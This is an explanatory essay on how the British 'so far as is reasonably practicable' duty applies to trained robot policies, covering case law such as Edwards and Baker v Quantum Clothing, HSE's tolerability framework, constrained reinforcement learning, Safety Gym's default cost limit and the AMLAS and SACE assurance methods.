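# What counts as a reasonably practicable risk reduction for a trained policy

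## The duty to reduce risk, and what a trained policy is

British health and safety law requires those who create risks at work to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), the standard for the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Risk specialists usually write "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and mean the same thing. Suppose a company has trained a robot to carry goods around a warehouse, and the robot collides with people less often than the company's own target allows. If another night of training might lower the collision rate further, must the company run it?

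The company must run the extra night, even if it has already met the target, unless it can show that the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. A chance of improvement is not enough on its own to require the extra night. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of this law, confirmed in December 2025 that the 1974 Act covers AI at work like any other technology, because it sets objectives without prescribing methods. The duty falls on whoever creates the risk, which in the warehouse may mean the developer, the operator or both.

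### Edwards and the burden of proof

In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have made the roof and sides of a road secure. According to the charity CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the owner an absolute duty to keep every travelling road secure, and an owner in breach escaped civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

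Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner discharges the burden of proof by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith also called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", so an owner need not take every possible precaution. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

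In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis a firm adopts a measure when the benefits exceed the costs. The test in *Edwards* deliberately favours safety, so a firm may have to adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an explainer for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times larger than the benefit the sacrifice must be before the firm can reject the measure. HSE has no formula for this factor.

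If an injured worker sues, the duty-holder has to show that the missing precaution was not worth taking. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on the accused in a criminal prosecution. So the robot company needs some estimate of what another night of training would cost and how many collisions it would prevent. A company that stopped training because the project plan set a Friday deadline has no such estimate, and that gap in its records counts against it.

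In the principles and guidelines it wrote for its own staff, HSE counts as sacrifice the costs of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, the productivity lost as a direct result, and any temporary shutdown, less whatever the duty-holder gains from the measure. For the extra night, that means the hire of processors, the engineers' hours spent re-testing the robot afterwards, and the cost of a delayed delivery, less any gain if the robot also comes out faster. The company's ability to pay does not count, because HSE wants a start-up with one rack of machines to face the same test as a multinational.

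### Three bands of risk

HSE places this weighing inside a wider scheme, the tolerability of risk framework, which it first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended to other work in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE would rule out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Tolerable risks are those that society will live with to secure some benefit, even if not everyone agrees to them, provided that they are ALARP and the duty-holder reviews them from time to time. Broadly acceptable risks are similar in size to those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually press for further reductions in these, although the duty to do what is reasonably practicable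 still applies. For an individual's risk of death, HSE puts the lower boundary of the tolerable range at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. These are guidelines, and HSE remarks that the upper limits rarely affect decisions because risks in most industries are well below them.

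### Good practice first, then further options

Inspectors mostly compare what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, the measures HSE has recognised as meeting the duty for that hazard. They seldom weigh risk against sacrifice from scratch. A firm that adopts such a measure need not assess the sacrifice and the remaining risk itself, because others did so when they settled the practice, but the legal duty stays with the firm. If it prefers another method, it must satisfy HSE that the method controls the risk at least as well.

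When good practice doesn't fully cover a risk, as in HSE's example of new technology, the duty-holder follows what good practice there is and then uses option appraisal to consider what more it could do. It is presumed to take those further measures, subject to a comparison of the risk with the sacrifice. Common sense is often enough to show that a very expensive measure with a marginal effect can be left out and that a cheap one with a significant effect must be taken. For unclear cases with serious consequences, HSE turns to a formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts risk and sacrifice into money, but treats the result as one consideration among several.

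The appraisal starts from the present situation, so the company has to ask what each further measure would add to the robot's current policy. When several measures pass the test, HSE expects the duty-holder to implement the option or combination that leaves the least risk without being grossly disproportionate, and will not accept a significantly cheaper option that protects less. A developer of a trained system nearly always has several measures available, so it cannot simply pick the cheapest.

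### Where HSE's guidance stands

Much of the detail above comes from guidance that HSE is now reworking. According to the version of HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* online in March 2025, HSE wrote its ALARP suite for inspectors judging unusual work, where good practice was not yet established, or work that could end in disaster. On 30 June 2025, HSE announced on its website that it was reviewing the inspectors' guidelines, which date from 2001 with minor updates in 2003, and directed readers to the National Archives for the old text. It also said that it was moving the tolerability framework to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

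By the middle of 2026, HSE had published no replacement for the guidelines on its public pages. Its account of how it regulates, as of June, describes the tolerability framework as unchanged and still in use, adds that the framework is not guidance for duty-holders, and does not mention new ALARP guidelines. HSE's index of regulatory pages in July listed enforcement principles, permissioning and fees, but nothing on ALARP. This omission is weak evidence that no replacement exists, since HSE may well have given its inspectors something internally. By April, HSE had also withdrawn *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its instruction for inspectors of major hazards.

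The review coincides with argument about the principle itself, most of it over nuclear power. According to British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026*, a critical commentary, the Fingleton review of nuclear regulation concluded that ALARP had become weighted too heavily towards protection. The government, working with industry and regulators, has published principles for applying ALARP more consistently and proportionately, titled *Nuclear industry*. It states that the principles do not change the legal duties.

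*Edwards* does not depend on any of this. HSE itself told its staff that the courts, not HSE, ultimately decide whether a duty-holder has complied. A developer in late 2026 can therefore rely on the case law and the framework, but it lacks a current public statement of how an inspector will do the weighing. This affects makers of trained systems more than most, because the old suite was for work without settled good practice.

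### The trained policy

A trained policy is a rule, learned from data or from trial and error, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The warehouse robot observes camera images and wheel readings, and its actions are speeds and steering angles. The rule is typically a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the training procedure and decide what to reward, but nobody writes the rule itself or can check it line by line like an ordinary controller's code.

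One common way to build safety into the training is to keep two scores. Write π for the policy and divide a run of the robot, called an episode, into steps t = 0, 1, …, T. At each step the robot is in some state s_t and takes an action a_t. The training software then records a reward r(s_t, a_t) for progress on the task and a cost c(s_t, a_t) for harm. Summing each over the episode and averaging over many episodes gives the expected reward and the expected cost:

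J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The developer then looks for the policy that solves the constrained problem

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget, the most expected cost that the policy may incur per episode. If the cost is 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts an hour, then d = 0.001 allows one contact in a thousand hours on average.

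In safety law, "cost" means the sacrifice made to reduce a risk, but in the constrained problem the cost J_C measures harm, so it belongs with the risk. If the company chooses a smaller d, its sacrifice is a lower J_R, meaning fewer deliveries, plus spending on computing and engineers' time, which the formula leaves out.

J_C alone is also not a measure of risk in the legal sense. HSE defines risk as the likelihood of harm together with its effect, but the cost above is 1 for both a brushed sleeve and a crushed foot. A worker who spends a 2,000-hour year beside a robot that exactly meets d = 0.001 can expect two contacts a year. The worker's yearly risk of death stays below one in a million only if fewer than one contact in two million is fatal, and it exceeds the 1 in 1,000 limit if more than one in 2,000 is. The same collision rate could therefore fall in any of HSE's three bands, depending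 on the robot's weight and speed. The average also doesn't show how risk is distributed. HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, and a fleet can meet its budget overall while the robot by the loading bay exceeds it.

Even a well-chosen budget only limits risk, whereas the duty also requires reductions below that limit where they are reasonably practicable. Nothing in the constrained problem favours a J_C below d, and where caution slows the robot down, the policy with the highest J_R will use the entire budget. The budget therefore resembles the line between HSE's tolerable and unacceptable bands. Meeting it shows that the risk is ALARP only if the developer considered a smaller d and found the sacrifice grossly disproportionate.

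### Mitigations that come by degrees

Once the robot meets its cost budget d, the developer still has four main ways to make it safer. It can train the policy for longer, or on more data, with d unchanged. It can choose a smaller d and train the policy to meet it. It can add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each of the policy's actions and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, for instance by braking. It can also use a larger safety margin, keeping more distance, time or force in reserve than its model of the situation requires, so that the robot stops a metre from a person where half a metre should be enough.

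These differ from the precautions that the guidance developed around. HSE describes controls as barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm, and warns its staff against demanding one barrier after another whatever the expense. A guard rail or a relief valve fits that description well. An inspector can see whether it is there, and a supplier can quote a price for it. A rail can be higher or lower, but a standard settled the height long ago and few people would argue over another centimetre.

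Training has no settled standard comparable to a barrier's height. The developer could always train for one more night, lower the budget from 0.001 to 0.0009, or widen the margin from 50 centimetres to 51. A filter looks more like a barrier, since a robot either has one or does not, but an engineer can still set its intervention threshold anywhere along a range. The presumption in favour of further measures then applies to measures with no natural size, and each small step may cost so little that refusing it looks hard to defend.

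Risk reductions for a trained policy also get cheaper over time. Computing prices fall, and a better training method can reach the same J_C with less computing, so a sacrifice that was grossly disproportionate when the robot went on sale may no longer be so a year later, even if the risk is unchanged. HSE already recognises that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. That may happen once or twice in a boiler's working life, but it could happen several times in the working life of a robot with a trained policy.

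The developer can also change these measures after release, which weakens a defence that owners of older plant often rely on. HSE accepts that a measure required on a new plant may not be required on an existing one, because retrofitting costs more than designing the measure in, the installation work has its own risks, and the old plant may have few years left. For a chemical plant, the cost of reaching machines already in service often decides whether a measure is required. For the robots, that cost is close to zero, because the developer can send a new policy or a wider margin to the whole fleet while it is charging, with no shutdown. The retrofit argument still applies in part, because a retrained policy is a new rule that the developer has to test again, and a bad update reaches every robot at once.

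## Relevant good practice, and what replaces it when there is none

Inspectors usually start by comparing a measure with relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), one of the inspectors' guidelines now under review, defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when applied properly to a relevant case. A sensible, popular and well-documented measure therefore doesn't count unless HSE has recognised it in this way.

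### Where good practice comes from

Approved Codes of Practice have the strongest legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a firm did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. HSE's own guidance is the other main source of good practice. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its sector. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and standard in the sector.

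For HSE to recognise a practice, the practice has to take account of the risks to individuals and society, the sacrifice and benefits, and the level of control the measures achieve. It should remove a hazard or control it at source by engineering where possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It also has to be defined clearly enough for a firm to see which circumstances it covers and what to do in them.

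Whether good practice is relevant depends on its scope. A standard for guarding industrial presses, however good, has no bearing on a robot that moves among people.

HSE may accept good practice in place of all or part of weighing risk against sacrifice, and sometimes a firm need do nothing more than follow it. HSE's example is recognised equipment standards, which give designers, manufacturers and suppliers a realistic way to meet their general duties under the 1974 Act. In high-hazard work, where one event could harm many people, HSE may want additional measures if the practice does not fully cover the circumstances.

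HSE also treats good practice as a minimum, however low a firm believes its own risk to be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on major accident hazards, quotes the principle from *Reducing risks, protecting people* that controls must implement authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". If a relevant standard requires an emergency stop button, the robot company can't leave it off just because tests show few collisions.

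### Common practice and best practice

Common practice is whatever most firms in a trade do. HSE may recognise it as good practice, but not just because it is common. Judges have taken a similar view in negligence claims. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about deafness in shipyards, Mr Justice Mustill said that an employer does not escape liability "simply by proving that other employers are just as negligent". He accepted that industry practice influences the standard, though not decisively.

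According to HSE, best practice usually means a standard of control above the legal minimum, so a firm does not break the law merely by falling short of it. Best practice still matters when a firm looks for further options, and HSE suggests that designers of new plant compare their work with the safety levels that other "best practice" designs have achieved. If a competitor's robot has half the collision rate, the firm knows that a further reduction is possible and needs a reason for not making it.

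### Baker v Quantum Clothing

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), five UK Supreme Court judges considered how far an employer may rely on an official code that leaves some workers at risk. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, which slightly damaged her hearing. The trial judge valued the injury at £5,000. The factory was within the limit of 90 decibels for such a day set by the Department of Employment's 1972 Code of Practice. Decibels are logarithmic, so 85 decibels carries about a third of the sound energy of 90. The code included a warning that its limits were not guaranteed to remove all risk, because people vary widely in susceptibility.

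Mrs Baker sued in negligence and under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge dismissed her claim. The Court of Appeal found the employer in breach of the Act from January 1978. It reasoned that a 1976 British Standard had let employers work out the risk below 90 decibels, and that once they had done so they could not have justified withholding ear protectors. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two.

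Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Engineers had told the trial judge that industry, HSE and the factory inspectors all worked to the 90-decibel limit. An employer with average knowledge could therefore rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a consultation on new European rules made a stricter standard generally known. The court allowed employers two years to act on it, so liability began on 1 January 1990. The majority did not need to decide whether ear protectors had been reasonably practicable before then, but Lord Mance said he would have considered current standards on that question too. Lord Dyson agreed, and said that an official body's view that a level of risk is acceptable is likely to be "cogent evidence" that an employer can reasonably disregard the risk.

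Part of Lord Mance's reasoning applies closely to mitigations that can be applied by degrees. He cited statistics showing that, for people aged 60 with 40 years of exposure, noise added about 6% to the risk of hearing damage at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. The risk fell gradually, with no obvious place to stop, and an employer who tried to eliminate all statistical risk would have had to go down to 80. The code gave employers a stopping point. A trained policy's collision rate also changes gradually as the developer adjusts the training, but no official body has chosen a stopping point for developers.

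Lord Dyson set limits on this protection. He said that no rule of law makes a code the standard of care, and that a code may lose its authority if lobbying has weakened it, if a whole industry has been apathetic about the risk, or if it has fallen behind the science. An employer who knows more than average may also have to do more. Two companies in the litigation, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had concluded by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels called for action, so the court held them to an earlier date than other employers, the beginning of 1985. Lord Mance, in the minority on this point, thought the companies had no new knowledge, only a different opinion about precautions, and that the ruling penalised them for taking noise more seriously than others did. Under the majority's approach, a developer that logs every simulated collision can probably rely on a general code less than an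 ordinary purchaser of the robot could, because it usually knows far more about its policy's failures than the people who write such codes.

Lord Kerr, who dissented along with Lord Clarke, pointed out that the code the employers relied on also contained a warning about susceptible workers. From 1976 they could have estimated how many would suffer, and the trial judge had found that cost was no valid reason to withhold voluntary hearing protection. Lord Kerr was especially critical of the expert advice. One engineer accepted that he had told employers how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought an employer's basic duty was to find out the likely dangers and then do what it reasonably could about them.

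The dissent is closer to HSE's approach, which asks firms whose circumstances fall partly outside good practice to look for further measures. The majority's view gives more certainty to a firm that follows an official limit, but it depended on evidence that a whole industry and its inspectors had treated the limit as the standard for years. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, a law firm's note on the ruling, concluded that it effectively eliminated claims for exposure between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1990. That slightly overstates the effect, because Courtaulds and Pretty Polly remained open to claims from 1985.

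The judgment also left some doubt about the disproportion factor. The Court of Appeal had suggested that an employer may refuse a precaution only if there is at least a "substantial disproportion" between its burden and the risk. Lord Mance called this an unjustified gloss on the words of the Act, while Lord Kerr kept the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*. The majority had already found the factory safe by the standards of its day, so the result did not depend on Lord Mance's remark. HSE's guidance uses gross disproportion, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the remark.

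### Candidates for a trained policy

The robot company could look in several places for a counterpart to the 90-decibel code. One is ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, which ISO published in December 2024. It covers AI elements in the safety-related electronics of production vehicles throughout their life, including deriving safety requirements, managing training data and arguing that the result is safe enough. HSE may recognise ISO's standards. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue quickly, before it has the agreement needed for a full international standard. The main obstacle is that the warehouse robot is not a road vehicle. The company can borrow the methods, and an inspector may well give it credit for doing so, but it can't assume that they settle the weighing. Even a carmaker has to derive its own tolerable error rates from the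 safety requirements for the whole vehicle.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued in January 2024, has a wider scope. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, across industries. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The robot is an example of the second case if ordinary code runs its emergency braking. The document also groups AI technologies by whether developers can apply existing functional safety standards to them, can fill the gaps with other known methods, or can do neither. But it is a technical report, which informs and sets no requirements, so a firm can't comply with it as it would with a code. The company can best use it as a source of options to appraise.

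Some good practice exists for the robot as a machine. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires them to detect people in their path and stop. If the standard covers the robot, the company should follow it or match its protection, however well the policy performs in tests. The gap in good practice is limited to how safe the learned behaviour must be once this protection is in place.

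Published safe-learning algorithms are a less obvious candidate, though a developer might argue that competent engineers use them. They are methods for solving the constrained problem with cost budget d. Constrained policy optimisation, published in 2017, limits each update to the policy so that it should stay within the budget. Lagrangian methods instead penalise the policy for each unit of cost, raising the penalty while the policy is over budget and lowering it when it is under. Both kinds accept whatever d the developer enters, so choosing one does not determine how much harm is acceptable.

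Researchers had also not settled which method works best. When a team at OpenAI compared them in 2019, constrained policy optimisation often exceeded the constraint limit despite its theoretical backing, and the simpler Lagrangian methods kept closer to it. HSE could in principle recognise a particular training method as good practice for a particular kind of machine, but it would need evidence of the control achieved on that machine. For now, a better published algorithm is an option that the company should consider and be able to justify rejecting.

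### Why a benchmark's default limit is not good practice

The same OpenAI team released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning algorithms. A simulated robot has to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards, some of which are only circles drawn on the floor. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. The team's software has a default cost limit of 25 per episode, and later toolkits have kept that figure. A newcomer can easily take a number that appears in paper after paper for an accepted standard of safety.

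The limit is there to make results comparable. Suppose one algorithm earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 25, and another earns 24 at a cost of 60. Nobody can rank them without deciding how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If researchers train both to the same limit and both meet it, they can compare the rewards alone. A limit of 10 or 40 would work just as well if everyone used it and the tasks stayed challenging.

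The default limit has little support under HSE's tests for recognising a practice. Nobody chose 25 by comparing injuries with the cost of preventing them, and the simulated hazards injure no one. The limit also stays the same from task to task, whatever a cost of 1 would represent in a real workplace. If the warehouse robot also spent 2.5% of its time in unsafe states, it would be unsafe for 90 seconds in every hour. That might be tolerable if "unsafe" meant passing slightly too close to a shelf, but not if it meant pressing against a person.

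The 90-decibel limit was also a round number on a continuous scale, so a figure isn't disqualified just because it is conventional. The noise limit differs from a default cost limit in how it was set. Burns and Robinson had measured hearing loss in people exposed to different noise levels. An expert committee then turned their findings into a code for a defined kind of exposure, the government published it, and inspectors enforced it. A cost budget could gain similar authority if a standards body set one for, say, robots of a given weight and speed working near people, and supported it with injury data. Until then, developers who cite the default limit have shown only that they used the same setting as other researchers.

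Safety-case guidance such as AMLAS and UL 4600 may be more promising, but it mainly covers how a developer should argue that its system is safe and does not set a cost budget.

### When good practice runs out

Where good practice doesn't fully cover a risk, the firm moves on to option appraisal. Regulators call this reasoning from first principles because the firm has to compare risk and sacrifice itself. HSE expects the firm to begin by reviewing its accident scenarios and the arrangements for managing them.

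The withdrawn circular on major hazards framed the appraisal as two questions for an operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE expected operators to start with a systematic list of possible measures, and observed that only in a minority of cases would they have nothing left to do short of shutting the plant. For a trained policy there is always another measure to list, so most of the appraisal consists of answering the second question. The circular also scaled the effort to the danger, so an operator whose risk was near the intolerable boundary needed a more thorough demonstration than one just above broadly acceptable. On the same approach, a light robot at walking pace would need a shorter case than a heavy one that travels quickly among pickers.

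The company can start by comparing the robot's hazards with similar ones. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE advises assessors who face uncertainty to draw on past experience of the same general kind of hazard and to work through credible scenarios. The nearest equivalent to the trained robot is probably a conventional driverless truck that follows fixed routes and has a standard system for detecting people. A departure from good practice must not increase the risk, so the robot must at least match the truck's safety record. The comparison covers only the hazards that the two machines share. The robot might choose an unexpected path because the lighting has changed, which a conventional truck doesn't do, so the company has to find such failures through its own tests and scenarios.

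When an accident could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. A very low estimated collision rate, which depends on a simulator and a model of how people move, will therefore persuade an inspector less than a physical limit on speed or a route that keeps robots and people apart. HSE also prefers to remove hazards at source, so the company should ask whether the robot needs to share an aisle with people at all before asking how much further to train the policy.

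### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

HSE doesn't yet treat AI as an ordinary workplace risk. In a December 2025 statement, it wrote that, as benchmarks develop, it wants AI risk to stop being novel so that firms manage it like any other. By "benchmarks" it appears to mean agreed yardsticks for safe use rather than research suites such as Safety Gym. In a later version of the statement, HSE kept the sentence about benchmarks and named no AI standard as good practice. It said that it was helping to develop international standards, had reviewed the main machinery safety standards for ways to support robotics and AI, and would publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

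The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has been more explicit about the gap. In its report on a 2023 pilot with the Environment Agency, ONR wrote that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark for regulating AI. The pilot was a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work out together, before wider deployment, how someone could show that a new technology is safe. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* reserves the method for particularly novel innovations, where there is too little deployment experience to determine good practice. ONR (2026) followed the pilot with a seven-month project on AI for computer vision and data classification, and published the results in May. Both applications concern recognising and sorting information, so the findings may not carry over to a policy that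 moves a machine.

ONR's position is harder because nuclear regulators are encouraging firms to rely more on good practice. *Ways of working*, the UK government's recent principles for nuclear sites, describes applying established good practice and standards as the usual way to approach the duty. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) adds that firms and regulators should use previous decisions, including relevant good practice, to avoid unnecessary analysis from first principles. ONR also accepts that there may be several valid ways to demonstrate ALARP, which helps the developer of an unusual system. But a developer whose system has no precedent can't avoid the analysis by citing earlier decisions.

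According to *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, a trade press report in Nuclear Engineering International, ONR set up a policy team whose work includes workshops for inspectors and companies on misunderstandings about relevant good practice.

ONR has commissioned research on what could fill the gap in relevant good practice for AI. In March 2026 its contractors, supported by the safety consultancy Adelard, completed a route map (ONR, 2026) that suggests the core elements of a framework for assessing AI systems and a programme of work to develop it. The route map relates the risk of deploying a system to its level of autonomy and the consequences if it fails. By that measure, a policy that steers a heavy robot without a human driver would need closer scrutiny than software that sorts inspection photographs for a person to check.

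## What AMLAS and UL 4600 ask a developer to show

Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence often justify a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of learned components have two main sources of guidance on writing one. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for a single learned component, such as the warehouse robot's policy. UL 4600 is an American standard for a whole autonomous product. A company that followed both would have a well-organised account of why its robot meets its collision target, but it would still have to show that going below the target was not reasonably practicable.

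### The six stages of AMLAS

The developer starts AMLAS with safety requirements for the whole system and finishes with a safety case for the learned component. Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims, reasons and evidence with blanks for the developer to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a car whose camera software has to recognise stop signs.

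In stage 1, the developer works out what the component must do for the system to be safe. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed, so the engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they would accept, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. From that rate they derive requirements for single video frames, allowing for the distance the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three. The software must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame. The software must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

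These figures make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second would give the software about 60 chances to detect the sign. At that frame rate, the software could report a phantom sign every ten seconds on average and still be close to the 1% limit, so the braking software has to wait for several detections before it acts. Misses are also unlikely to be random, because software that can't detect a sign through fog will probably miss it in frame after frame.

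In stage 2, the developer therefore turns the three requirements from stage 1 into a performance requirement and a robustness requirement for the model. The example measures performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how accurately it places them. The model must score at least 0.90, and to be robust it must keep that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting and damage to the sign, and with up to half the sign hidden. The developer must also justify the translation by showing that a model scoring 0.90 would meet the stage 1 requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the original version of the method, warn that a system can pass on a single measure and still behave in unintended ways.

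Stage 3 requires data that is relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to find and remove any that show signs not used on UK roads. The team also adds synthetic images because it has too few taken in heavy rain. It keeps separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification, and the developers never see the verification set.

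AMLAS first considers the developer's costs at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues accept that financial and practical concerns may leave the data short of the ideal, as long as the developer records a clear rationale. One of their examples is data on a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which nobody could practicably collect. They do not specify how large an expense justifies a gap in the data. Under British law, the expense must be grossly disproportionate to the risk that better data would remove.

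In stage 4, the developer trains candidate models, tests them on the internal data, chooses one and keeps a log of the decisions. In stage 5, a separate team tries to make the chosen model fail, using difficult cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The team may also use formal verification to prove mathematically that disturbances below a certain size will not change the model's output for the samples checked. Paterson and colleagues give an example where the model's score stays above 0.90 until a measure of fog reaches 0.5. If the car will not normally meet fog that thick, the team can argue that the model is robust enough.

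In stage 6, the developer installs the model in the real system and tests it again, because the version that runs on the car's small computer may perform worse than the original. Throughout the system's life, software checks the running model against its requirements and switches to a fallback if necessary, while people watch for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues cite a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose team reopened the original hazard analysis after problems emerged in use.

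If a model fails a requirement, the developer goes back to an earlier stage and tries again; otherwise, the developer goes on to the next stage.

### Choosing among models that already pass

Training is partly random, so each run gives a slightly different model, and several may meet every requirement. The developer then selects the one that best balances the requirements, which may conflict. Paterson and colleagues call this model "optimal".

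Suppose two candidate models are within the limits. One misses the sign in 3% of frames and reports one that isn't there in 0.8%, while the other misses it in 4% and reports one that isn't there in 0.3%. Neither is better on both counts, so both are Pareto optimal. The developer has to judge whether a missed frame or a false alarm is worse for this car, and record the reason in the log. This comparison considers degrees of safety, but only among models that the developer has already trained and that already pass.

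The optimal model doesn't have to be the safest one. Paterson and colleagues recognise that developers also want models that perform well and that people can reuse and interpret, but require them to show that these aims do not compromise the safety requirements. If those requirements allowed a collision rate of up to 3%, the robot company could choose a policy with a 2% rate over one with 1% because it delivers more parcels. Under the appraisal that HSE describes, the company would have to take the safer policy unless the lost deliveries were grossly disproportionate to the collisions avoided.

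Stage 4 of AMLAS treats cost as context, the background against which a reviewer reads a claim. The central claim is that the model was developed sufficiently, and the context lists constraints such as performance, cost and resources. A company that had set aside two weeks of computing could list that limit and argue that it had developed the policy sufficiently given that limit. The argument pattern doesn't require the company to justify the limit itself. In *Edwards*, by contrast, the mine owner had to prove that the expense of a further precaution outweighed the risk.

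The 2021 guidance gives one reason to stop training, which is to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. In its example, developers end a run when the loss, a measure of the model's error, has stayed within a small tolerance for ten iterations. A flat loss curve would help the robot company's ALARP argument, because another night of training that doesn't improve the policy doesn't reduce risk. But a richer simulator or a second network might still reduce collisions, even if more training with the present data and network would not.

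Paterson and colleagues want the development log to record which training techniques the team chose, why it chose them and what improvement in performance it saw. If the developer also recorded what each technique cost, the log would contain much of the information needed for an option appraisal.

### Where the acceptable level of risk comes from

Neither the 2021 guidance nor the 2025 article contains a step at which the developer shows that the remaining risk is ALARP. Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component. They take the safety requirements for the whole system, including the targets for acceptable risk, as an input from regulations or experts in the field. They suggest deriving those targets from an existing system, existing standards, or the views of people who know the setting, which may include its legal framework. A British developer could bring in the ALARP duty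 when setting those targets, before stage 1 begins.

The York group has also written SACE, a companion method for the safety of a whole autonomous system. Version 1.1, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), came out in July. Its eight stages run from describing where the system will operate to verifying that it is safe there, and one covers what happens when the system strays outside its intended conditions. The top claim of the safety case is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its life. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as extremely hard to define, partly because people may tolerate a risk from an autonomous machine differently from the same risk in a conventional one. They leave the definition to other research and assume that an acceptable one exists, as Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues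 (2022) did in the first version. SACE treats legal and ethical considerations as acceptance criteria that others have already set.

A developer could define "sufficiently safe" as tolerable and ALARP. The top claim would then match British law, but the developer could no longer support it just by proving that the system meets its requirements. The developer would also have to explain why it rejected each further measure. That explanation would fit naturally into SACE's activities for justifying the design or for defining mitigations for hazardous failures.

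Setting the level at the start is reasonable for many components. An engineer who specifies a relief valve, for example, knows roughly what the next size up costs. But an engineer who writes "95% of frames" for a learned component can't know what reaching 96% would take until training in stage 4. By then the requirement is fixed, and the developers have a reason to reopen it only if they cannot meet it. An ALARP appraisal of a trained policy therefore has to take place both before and after training, and it has to involve the people who did the training.

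This also limits what AMLAS can do as relevant good practice. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported guidance for defence, the English health service and the car industry, and HSE can recognise guidance from other government departments. If HSE recognised AMLAS, the company would have an accepted way of organising its evidence, but it would still need an accepted collision rate from another source.

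### AMLAS for a policy that learns by trial and error

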